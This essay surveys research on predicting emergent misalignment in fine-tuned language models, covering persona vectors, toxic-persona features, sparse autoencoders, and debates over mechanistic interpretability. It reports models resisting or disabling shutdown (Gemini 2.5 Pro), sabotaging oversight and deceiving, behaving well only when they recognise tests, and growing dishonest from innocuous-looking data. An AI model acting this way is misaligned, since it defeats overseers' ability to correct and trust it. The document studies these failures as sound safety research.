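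Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. The fine-tuned model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, which prompted them to ask it other questions. Before publishing, they gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Boing Boing (2025) quotes them as saying that the researchers found the real results "highly surprising". This is better evidence than asking people afterwards whether they had expected the results. But the researchers were rating results they had been shown, and nobody had asked them to read the training data and predict its effect.

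### A trait as a direction

Later in 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a way to anticipate such changes from a model's internals in *Persona Vectors*, a paper from Anthropic. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activity that stands for a character trait, so it is a feature in the sense used here. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can extract one from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. The model answers some questions under instructions to show the trait and others under instructions to suppress it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases:

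v = mean(h when showing the trait) − mean(h when suppressing it)

The projection of any other activations h onto v, h · v / |v|, measures how far they point in that direction. Suppose a layer has two neurons, which average (4, 5) when the model is playing an evil character and (1, 1) when it is playing a kind one. The difference gives v = (3, 4), which has length 5, so activations of (2, 3) have a projection of (2 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 3.6.

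To screen training data, a researcher runs the original model over the examples and averages the projections of their answers, then subtracts the average for the model's own answers to the same requests. If the difference is large, training should move the model towards the trait. The difference is more informative than the first average alone, because murder mysteries might score high on "evil" without teaching the model anything new.

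This might work for a simple reason. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can have the effect of adding the same vector b to the model's activations on every input. If b is a multiple of the persona vector for a trait, fine-tuning is equivalent to pushing the model towards that trait directly, and the model takes on every behaviour associated with it. On this view, shifting towards "evil" is an easier way to fit the insecure code than learning only to write bad code. The same work also says that persona vectors predict and control the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces.

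The method also works only if the direction keeps its meaning as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence that it does. Directions extracted early in the training of a language model, OLMo-3-7B, still steered the same traits in the finished chatbot. However, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure could not extract a direction for every trait. When it failed, the researchers could take one from a related fine-tuned model instead. They left open whether their map of a model's traits still holds after fine-tuning.

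A forecaster who uses persona vectors also has to decide which traits to check. Now that we know about emergent misalignment, we would naturally project a dataset of insecure code onto "evil". Before 2025, someone might have checked "careless" instead. Checking a hundred traits is easy, but a change that matches none of them would still go unnoticed.

### The toxic persona

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) started from models that fine-tuning had changed, instead of a list of traits. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. All of this training made the model misaligned, while good advice on the same subjects did not. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice.

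To find out what had changed inside, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and pick out the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most.
2. Push the original model along each of these directions and see whether it becomes misaligned.
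3. Push the misaligned models the opposite way and see whether they recover.
4. Keep the ten features with the strongest effects, and look up the texts that activate them.

Wang and colleagues called the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers.

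All of this was reduction, in Anderson's sense, because the researchers knew which models were misaligned and looked for the cause. They then asked whether the feature could also serve as a warning, and found that the rise in its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Having used some of the same models to select the feature weakens this result, although they report that a single misaligned model was enough to find the most relevant features.

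In a second test, which comes closer to prediction, Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. The model became mildly misaligned when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and when 75% were bad for code. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. A company that saw this rise would have reason to inspect its data, since the rise predicted the effect of a larger share of bad examples. Whether it was also a warning about the model trained on 5% bad data, or a false alarm, depends on whether that model misbehaves in ways too rare for the test to catch.

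The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. This model scored zero on the main misalignment test too, but in other tests it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more than before. The feature's higher activity was a sign of a real problem that the main test had missed, although it took further behavioural tests to identify it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was favourable. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had questions that brought it out and could grade the answers automatically. Fine-tuning was short, so little else in the model had changed. When they ranked features using only the training data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones still came in the top 100. Someone reading that list might have become suspicious, but finding out which features matter still requires knowing what behaviour to look for.

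Other researchers have since found similar features in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four models with public weights before and after fine-tuning. Pushing an aligned model along a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for the origin of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

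### Which questions bring out the change

A misaligned model misbehaves more on some questions than on others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used only the original model to predict which. They averaged its activations over all the requests in a training set, and measured how far the activations for each of 822 new questions were from that average. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give its most harmful answers to the questions whose activations had been closest to the average.

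Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they are based on averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at whichever layer gave the best result. The correlation is probably weaker for single questions.

The distance also depends only on the requests in the training data, not on the answers. Betley and colleagues paired the same requests with secure code in one training set and insecure code in another. Every question would therefore be equally far from both training sets, yet only the insecure code made the model hostile. Distance can help predict where a change will appear once we know from other evidence that there will be one.

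*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) had some success with an even less interpretable predictor. It measured how strongly each question activated the original model along 150 random directions, which nobody claims stand for anything, and used these measurements to fit a formula to the scores that the fine-tuned model's answers received. On questions left out of the fitting, the formula explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. Fitting the formula requires scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned, so the method can extend test results to new questions but can't predict the effects of fine-tuning in advance.

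Small changes in wording show the limits of these predictors. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, the harmfulness of the answers had an average spread of 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. They tried to predict this variation from distance, from a misalignment direction taken from the fine-tuned model, and from a direction fitted to the harmfulness of its answers to other questions. The table gives the rank correlations. Distance would need a strongly negative correlation to be a useful predictor.

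| Model and training data | Change to the question | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Random tokens | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
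| | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Distance was nearly useless here, although it had worked well for questions on different subjects. The fitted direction did best in every case, but it requires the fine-tuned model's answers, as does the formula based on random directions.

### Directions that do not transfer

If every misaligned model shifted in the same direction, researchers could find that direction once and watch for it in every new model. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different harmful datasets have very similar misalignment directions. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the directions had a similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, so those two directions were unrelated.

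The researchers then tried to repair a model that gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction reduced this rate to 1.3%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%.

Li and colleagues also dispute that the model takes on an evil persona. They found that harmfulness was consistently related to a question's distance from the training data in the fine-tuned models, but not in models they had simply instructed to be evil. They conclude that fine-tuning spreads a behaviour to similar inputs rather than switching the model to a new character. The evidence doesn't quite rule out a persona, because the same pattern would appear if fine-tuning strengthened a character more on questions that resemble the training data.

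Another proposed warning sign has proved less reliable. Turner and colleagues had seen the direction of a model's weight changes turn suddenly at about the point where the model became misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on harmful and sound financial advice. They saw such a turn in the first phase of harmful training but not in later phases, and it did not consistently accompany misalignment. Their model also recovered after a few dozen sound examples and then seemed immune to further harmful training. But the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and once the lengths matched, the model could become misaligned again.

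Researchers can also predict the wrong quantity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in what they do wrong, and that a low rate can hide a large shift in one behaviour. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that their models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice to users. A forecast that the models would become more misaligned would be correct for both groups but would not distinguish between them.

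### Attention heads behind the direction

None of these predictions uses a circuit. Researchers define a persona vector from behaviour by asking the model to act in a certain way and recording its activations. They don't need to know which heads and neurons produce those activations, or how later layers turn them into a hostile answer. The toxic persona feature comes from the activations themselves, but researchers again identified its role by its effect on behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that understanding how such features interact may require "deeper investigation (perhaps at the level of circuits)".

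Haseeb and Tahir (2026) took an early step towards predicting changes of character in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, using a model with 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned it separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each version, they inserted the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved its activations in the misalignment direction. Of 368 heads, the same three were among the five with the largest effect in all three versions.

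They then put the original outputs of the top five heads back into each fine-tuned model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, alongside the average for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | All heads fine-tuned | Top five restored | Five random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
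| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to the misbehaviour, though the test used only nine questions and more than half of the medical model's misaligned answers remained. But Haseeb and Tahir could find the heads only after training three misaligned models, and they used the misalignment direction to find them. In their study, the higher-level description guided the search for parts, as it usually has in physics.

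To predict such a change from circuits, a researcher would instead start with the original model's attention heads and neurons and a set of insecure code, work out which heads and neurons training on that code would alter, and derive from this that the model would recommend antifreeze. When persona vectors predict a change correctly, they support the idea that a trait can be a useful unit of prediction in its own right, but they do not show that anyone could have derived the trait from its parts.

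### Forecasts from reading the data

A forecaster can also try to predict changes of character from the training data, without examining the network's internals. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Alignment Forecasting* with over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase a given fault, such as flattery or deception. They measured the faults by giving the models multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation.

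Leading language models did poorly when asked directly for a probability, with AUC-ROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Chen and colleagues did better by splitting up the problem. A language model rated how coherently the dataset pushed towards the fault in question and how broadly it pushed towards bad behaviour in general. A simple formula combined these ratings with how often the fault had appeared in earlier experiments and how often the model showed it before fine-tuning. On datasets and stronger models not used to fit the formula, its AUC-ROC was 0.80. The formula relied almost entirely on the rating for bad behaviour in general, which fits the observation that narrow faults in the data can lead to broader bad behaviour.

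To be useful for forecasting, a persona vector would have to beat this score or catch cases that a reader misses. The two methods could be compared fairly on the same datasets.

Someone reading a dataset may miss much of how it will change a model, because some data looks harmless. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues used software to find 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary training material but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated way, for example by making it resist being shut down. Machine learning researchers were tested on a sample of 64, and in 63% of trials they correctly identified a behaviour that the dataset produces, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This quantifies the surprise that Betley and colleagues had recorded, though the search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict.

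A leading language model scored 86% on the same sample. This is compatible with the poor results in the test by Chen and colleagues because the tasks differ. Every dataset in the sample changed some behaviour, so the forecaster only had to recognise which behaviour changed. Chen and colleagues asked whether a particular fault would increase in a particular model, and in about four cases out of five it didn't.

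The effect of fine-tuning depends on the model as well as the data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 models with public weights, mostly in very large ones, and stopping training early usually prevented it. Size is not a reliable guide, though, because Haseeb and Tahir's 3-billion-weight model readily became misaligned when fine-tuned on bad advice. Reading a dataset does not show how a particular model will respond to it, so measurements on the model itself should help.

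One of the methods that Ye and colleagues used to build their datasets makes such a measurement without opening the network. It instructs a model to hold a trait and scores every answer y to a request x in an ordinary dataset by how much the instruction raises the answer's probability:

score = log p(y | instruction, x) − log p(y | x)

An answer can be scored by how much more probable it becomes when the model is instructed to show a trait. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so an answer whose probability doubles scores 0.69, and many small preferences of this kind add up. Training on the highest-scoring answers can pass on the trait even if none of them mentions it. Like a persona vector, the score compares the model with and without the trait, but it uses only output probabilities. Methods of this kind worked better for simple preferences than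 for open-ended behaviours.

Ye and colleagues also mention that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, partly on a dataset of business skills and discovered after release that this data had made the model more dishonest. The dataset looked like ordinary training material. Anthropic used what it learned to improve the training of the next version, Opus 4.8. This dataset would be a good test of whether persona vectors can give a warning in time, because any developer would think to check for dishonesty and could project the data onto a dishonesty direction without first training the model on it.

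## Whether the limits are practical or principled

Nobody has derived a change of character from a model's circuits, or worked out in advance how GPT-2 chooses between two names that both appear twice. These limits may be practical, because researchers lack time and good enough tools. But the parts may be the wrong place to start, however much anyone learns about them, as Anderson believed of large collections of particles. In that case the limits would be principled, and better tools would not remove them.

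### The complex-systems argument

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) comes close to calling the limits principled. It describes today's models as complex systems, which have huge numbers of components, many weak connections between them, and properties that a few of those components would not have on their own. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, much as the work on persona vectors did, and to spend less effort on neurons and circuits.

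The comparison with weather supports a weaker conclusion. Forecasters ignore individual molecules, but their models use equations derived from more basic physical laws to calculate how air moves and changes temperature. Forecasters therefore predict from a mechanism at an intermediate level, as researchers hope to do with circuits. Temperature is a useful summary because air contains vast numbers of interchangeable molecules. The attention heads in a trained network are not interchangeable, so an average over them may leave out information needed to predict the network's behaviour.

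Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might fill a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if a description a billion times shorter captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will find a short explanation of a whole model. It doesn't rule out a short explanation of one behaviour, or a long explanation that people consult a piece at a time.

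They also warn that a shortened explanation loses the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often dangerous. GPT-2's indirect-object circuit fits this warning, since it named the wrong person with high confidence in some ordinary sentences about necklaces. But top-down descriptions have the same weakness. The essay *Interpretability through two lenses* expresses hope for laws of language models as general as those of thermodynamics, and a reader objected that such laws would be too coarse for safety. The reader wrote that a single quantity averaged over millions of weights will not reveal whether a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to ignore its safety training.

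The rest of their argument is that the field has a poor record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on interpretability "roughly nonexistent". Potts disagrees in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, noting that Zeiler and Fergus used a new interpretability method to find a state-of-the-art image classifier in 2013. Such gains show that the work has been useful, but not that it lets us predict behaviour. We also can't tell from a poor record which kind of limit we face, because a hard but solvable problem would lead to the same record.

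### Computational irreducibility

Another argument for principled limits comes from Stephen Wolfram's work on cellular automata. In the simplest kind, a row of black and white cells changes step by step according to a fixed rule. Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. This rule has a shortcut. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start. Under rule 30, a cell's new colour also depends on its current colour, and Wolfram conjectured that there is no comparable shortcut. He called a process computationally irreducible if finding its outcome takes about as much work as running it.

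If trained networks were irreducible, no knowledge of their circuits would let anyone predict their behaviour with much less work than running them. To make this claim precise, let f be a particular trained network and b the property we want to forecast, such as whether an answer is harmful. Let D be the distribution of inputs we care about and ε the share of wrong forecasts we can accept. The claim is then that every forecasting method g satisfies

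if P(g(x) ≠ b(f(x))) ≤ ε for x drawn from D, then cost(g) ≥ c · cost(f)

where cost is the computation needed for one input, and c is close to 1. In words, any method that is accurate enough takes nearly as much computation as the network.

This statement concerns one set of trained weights, so it isn't enough to show that some networks of the same design have no shortcut. It also concerns one property, and others may be easier to predict. Even if nobody can predict which cells will be black under rule 30, for example, about half of them seem to be. The statement also depends on the accuracy required, because a rough forecast may take much less work than a perfect one. Computer scientists have found it extremely hard to prove how much computation a task requires at minimum, even for simple, well-defined functions, so a proof for a large language model seems very unlikely.

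The claim of irreducibility is false for some networks. Anyone can predict the output of the modular addition network by adding two numbers, which takes far less work than running the network. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves observe that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, so a smaller computation gives roughly the same results. Irreducibility is more plausible for a model that writes thousands of tokens, uses other programs and reads their results, because each output becomes part of the next input, as in an automaton.

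Even a proof of irreducibility would allow general predictions. In any automaton where each cell depends only on itself and its two neighbours, changing one cell can't affect anything more than 100 places away within 100 steps. This holds for every starting row, including those nobody has run. A proof would, however, count against the top-down approach, because if no method can forecast a property without nearly repeating the computation, a method based on high-level patterns can't either. Hendrycks and Hiscott think such patterns are often sufficient to predict a model, so they can't also hold that its behaviour is irreducible.

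Sceptics sometimes combine irreducibility with the separate problem that nobody knows what inputs a model will receive once people use it. This uncertainty would limit forecasts of the model's behaviour even if we understood the network perfectly, just as a perfect understanding of a calculator would not tell us which sums people will enter.

### How much of a network people need to explain

Networks do well on examples they never saw in training, which is one reason to expect them to contain structure. A network that had only memorised its training examples could not do this, so networks that do well on new examples must have picked up regularities in the training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They acknowledge that this depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory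 Optimism. A network might well rely on real regularities that no person could follow.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on modular addition, debated this with sceptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. He argued that the inside of a language model could have been an incomprehensible mess, but researchers keep finding recognisable parts, such as neurons that respond to French text. The sceptics replied that a neuron active on French might be doing something more specific than the label "French" suggests.

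To measure how much an explanation leaves out, researchers replace a component's output with what the explanation predicts and calculate how much this reverses the increase in loss caused by ablating the component. If ablation raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.5 and the replacement brings it down to 3.1, the explanation accounts for 80% of the component's contribution. Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the scores of words the model is about to repeat. This description accounted for 77% of the head's contribution, and a more specific one accounted for 30–40%.

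The sceptics thought that an explanation of a large model might have to account for about 99% of its performance. By this measure, even GPT-2 small is most of the way from an ablated model to GPT-4. They roughly estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5, and could leave out the abilities that make the stronger model dangerous. Nanda answered that the two models differ mainly in a few crucial places, where an incomplete explanation could still be right. But he said he would be notably less optimistic if convinced that explanations had to reach 99%.

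How much of a model we need to understand depends on what we want to predict. Huang and colleagues could flag many of a model's wrong answers about cities while knowing only part of how it finds a country. Someone who wants to show that a model has no tendency to deceive must account for nearly everything in it, and Nanda agreed that this might mean explaining 99.9% of the model. The sceptics' argument is therefore strong against using circuits to guarantee how a model will behave, but much weaker against using them to warn of particular failures.

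Exact access to a network also makes explanations easier to test than in physics or biology. The tests can still mislead, as when backup heads made GPT-2's main name-moving heads look unimportant.

### The results on sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which OpenAI researchers later used to split GPT-4o's activations into features and find the toxic persona. The DeepMind team expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

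In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers based on sparse autoencoders with ordinary linear probes, which can use all of a layer's activations. The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. On an out-of-distribution test with new jailbreaks, the linear probes were nearly perfect and the sparse autoencoder classifiers did worse. The team then cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders.

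*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025) tested four other situations where interpretable features might help: too few training examples, very few examples of one class, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Sparse autoencoders performed best on some datasets. But combining them with ordinary classifiers did not consistently give better results than combining ordinary classifiers alone. The two studies are not independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both.

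*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests a reason for the poor results. It tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Different parts can add up to the same total, as 5 + 7 and 3 + 9 both make 12, so an autoencoder can learn to reproduce the total without finding the parts the network uses.

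These are practical failures of one method. Other ways of dividing up a network may work better, and neither classification study tested circuits. The linear probes that performed better also use a model's activations, so the results support looking inside a model to predict its behaviour. But they weaken the idea that a predictor will work better on new inputs because people can interpret it.

### The pragmatic programme

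After these results, Nanda's team changed direction. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. In December 2025 the team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends that researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, try the simplest methods first, and judge every method by how well it performs on that task.

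Hendrycks called this outcome "entirely foreseeable". But the team's reasons for doubt are mostly practical, and it does not say that complete understanding is impossible in principle. Sparse autoencoders reproduce activations with errors that show no sign of disappearing, backup parts interfere with ablations, and models increasingly work through long exchanges with other programs. The team says it can't rule out that more ambitious work will succeed with enough time and money.

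One of its main examples comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic researchers found a direction associated with being tested by comparing just one pair of prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better. The 8% may better predict how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, but only if the subtraction didn't cause some of the misbehaviour. The DeepMind team calls this possibility a core difficulty of such experiments.

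In another example, researchers predicted a model's behaviour from its written reasoning, without looking inside the model. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown program. The researchers read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, as their explanation had predicted.

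The team acknowledges that the pragmatic approach has a weakness too, because a method can score well on a test without working elsewhere. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and miss every model that lies without writing this. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers judge their work by such scores, they will stop trying to understand the model. A reader of the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

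### The ambitious programme

In 2023 the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, described the bolder hope that, with enough effort, researchers might break down any claim about a whole model into claims about its circuits. If a circuit is small enough, claims about its behaviour become mathematical questions. Leo Gao defends a version of this programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He wants circuits that are sufficient for a behaviour, so they produce it alone, and necessary, so the model cannot produce it without them.

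Gao's case for understanding rests partly on prediction. Future AI systems will probably differ from today's, and someone who has fixed a fault without knowing why the fix works can't tell when it will stop working. Gao compares this to repairing software by changing settings until it runs. Someone who understands the cause has a better idea of which changes would bring the fault back. This is a reason to want understanding, but it does not show that researchers can get enough of it.

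Gao's evidence that the limits can be overcome comes from training models to have sparse circuits. The GPT-2 circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and does not explain the neurons. Gao reports that sparse models perform tasks of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao's test was also somewhat stricter, because his team replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all kinds of training text, while Wang and colleagues had used averages over similar prompts.

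This shows that some networks have circuits simple enough for a person to understand in a day. But Gao's team trained these networks from scratch to be easier to interpret, and Gao only guesses that the methods will extend to existing models. He also says that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, which he takes as a sign that the field has a clear way to measure progress. Someone who thinks the limits are principled would expect the score to stay at zero, so any clear rise would support Gao's view.

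A critic replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question perfectly would not be much easier, because it would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Gross and colleagues had a similar problem when they could not show that many small, unexplained errors cancel out. The critic concluded that ambitious researchers will have to accept good but uncertain arguments, which would make their work look much like pragmatic research. The critic still supports much of the ambitious research and thinks it is more likely to apply to very different future systems.

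Neither programme has clearly won as of 2026. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats them as two of six current directions in the field. Nanda and other DeepMind researchers have published work on making probes ready for use in Gemini, which fits the pragmatic view. In support of the ambitious view, researchers studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters were able to find an input that disrupts its counting. This is the kind of benefit Gao expects from understanding, though only for one narrow behaviour. ARC's estimates beat sampling for random networks, but have not yet done so for a network with learned structure.

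### Stating when a finding should carry over

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers on either side should specify, for every claim, the quantity measured, the intervention used, and which rival explanations the evidence can't distinguish. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could make the evidence seem stronger than it was. That share depends on how one reads words such as "encodes", which they took as a causal claim but some researchers may use more loosely.

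The main example in Joshi and colleagues' paper is refusal. Suppose that adding a certain direction to a model's activations makes it refuse more harmful requests. This result would not establish that the model itself uses that direction to refuse, or that adding it will work against new jailbreaks. Joshi and colleagues use transportability, a theory of when a cause found in one setting will have the same effect in another, to say when the result should carry over.

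In the simplest case, prompts come in several kinds z, and researchers know the effect of the intervention on each kind. The effect on a new set of prompts is then

effect(new) = Σ effect(z) × share(z, new)

where share(z, new) is the proportion of the new prompts that are of kind z. The mixture of prompts can change, but several things must stay the same. The model must have the same weights, and researchers must intervene in the same place and with the same strength. The effect on each kind of prompt must not change, and the old and new prompts must not differ in any other way that alters it. Every kind of prompt in the new set must also have appeared in the original tests.

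With invented numbers, a claim about refusal might read:

> Adding direction v with strength 4 at layer 12 of model M raises its refusal rate for harmful requests by 60 percentage points in English and 20 in French. We expect the same for any mixture of the two, as long as M keeps its current weights and instructions and users do not disguise their requests. Other directions may have the same effect.

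With an effect of 60 points on English prompts and 20 points on others, a test set that is 90% English gives an average effect of 56 points. For users who write only a quarter of their requests in English, the forecast is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30 points. The claim doesn't cover requests in verse, so forecasting the effect on those would require new tests.

Joshi and colleagues say that clear conditions make failures on new data, such as those of sparse autoencoders, predictable. So far they have explained such failures only after the fact, and they leave advance tests to future work. Knowing a circuit can help with the hard part, which is identifying the differences between prompts that matter. From the description of GPT-2's indirect-object algorithm, anyone could have listed the condition that only one name is repeated, but no one would have thought to list the object being given away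 in the prompt, which may also matter.
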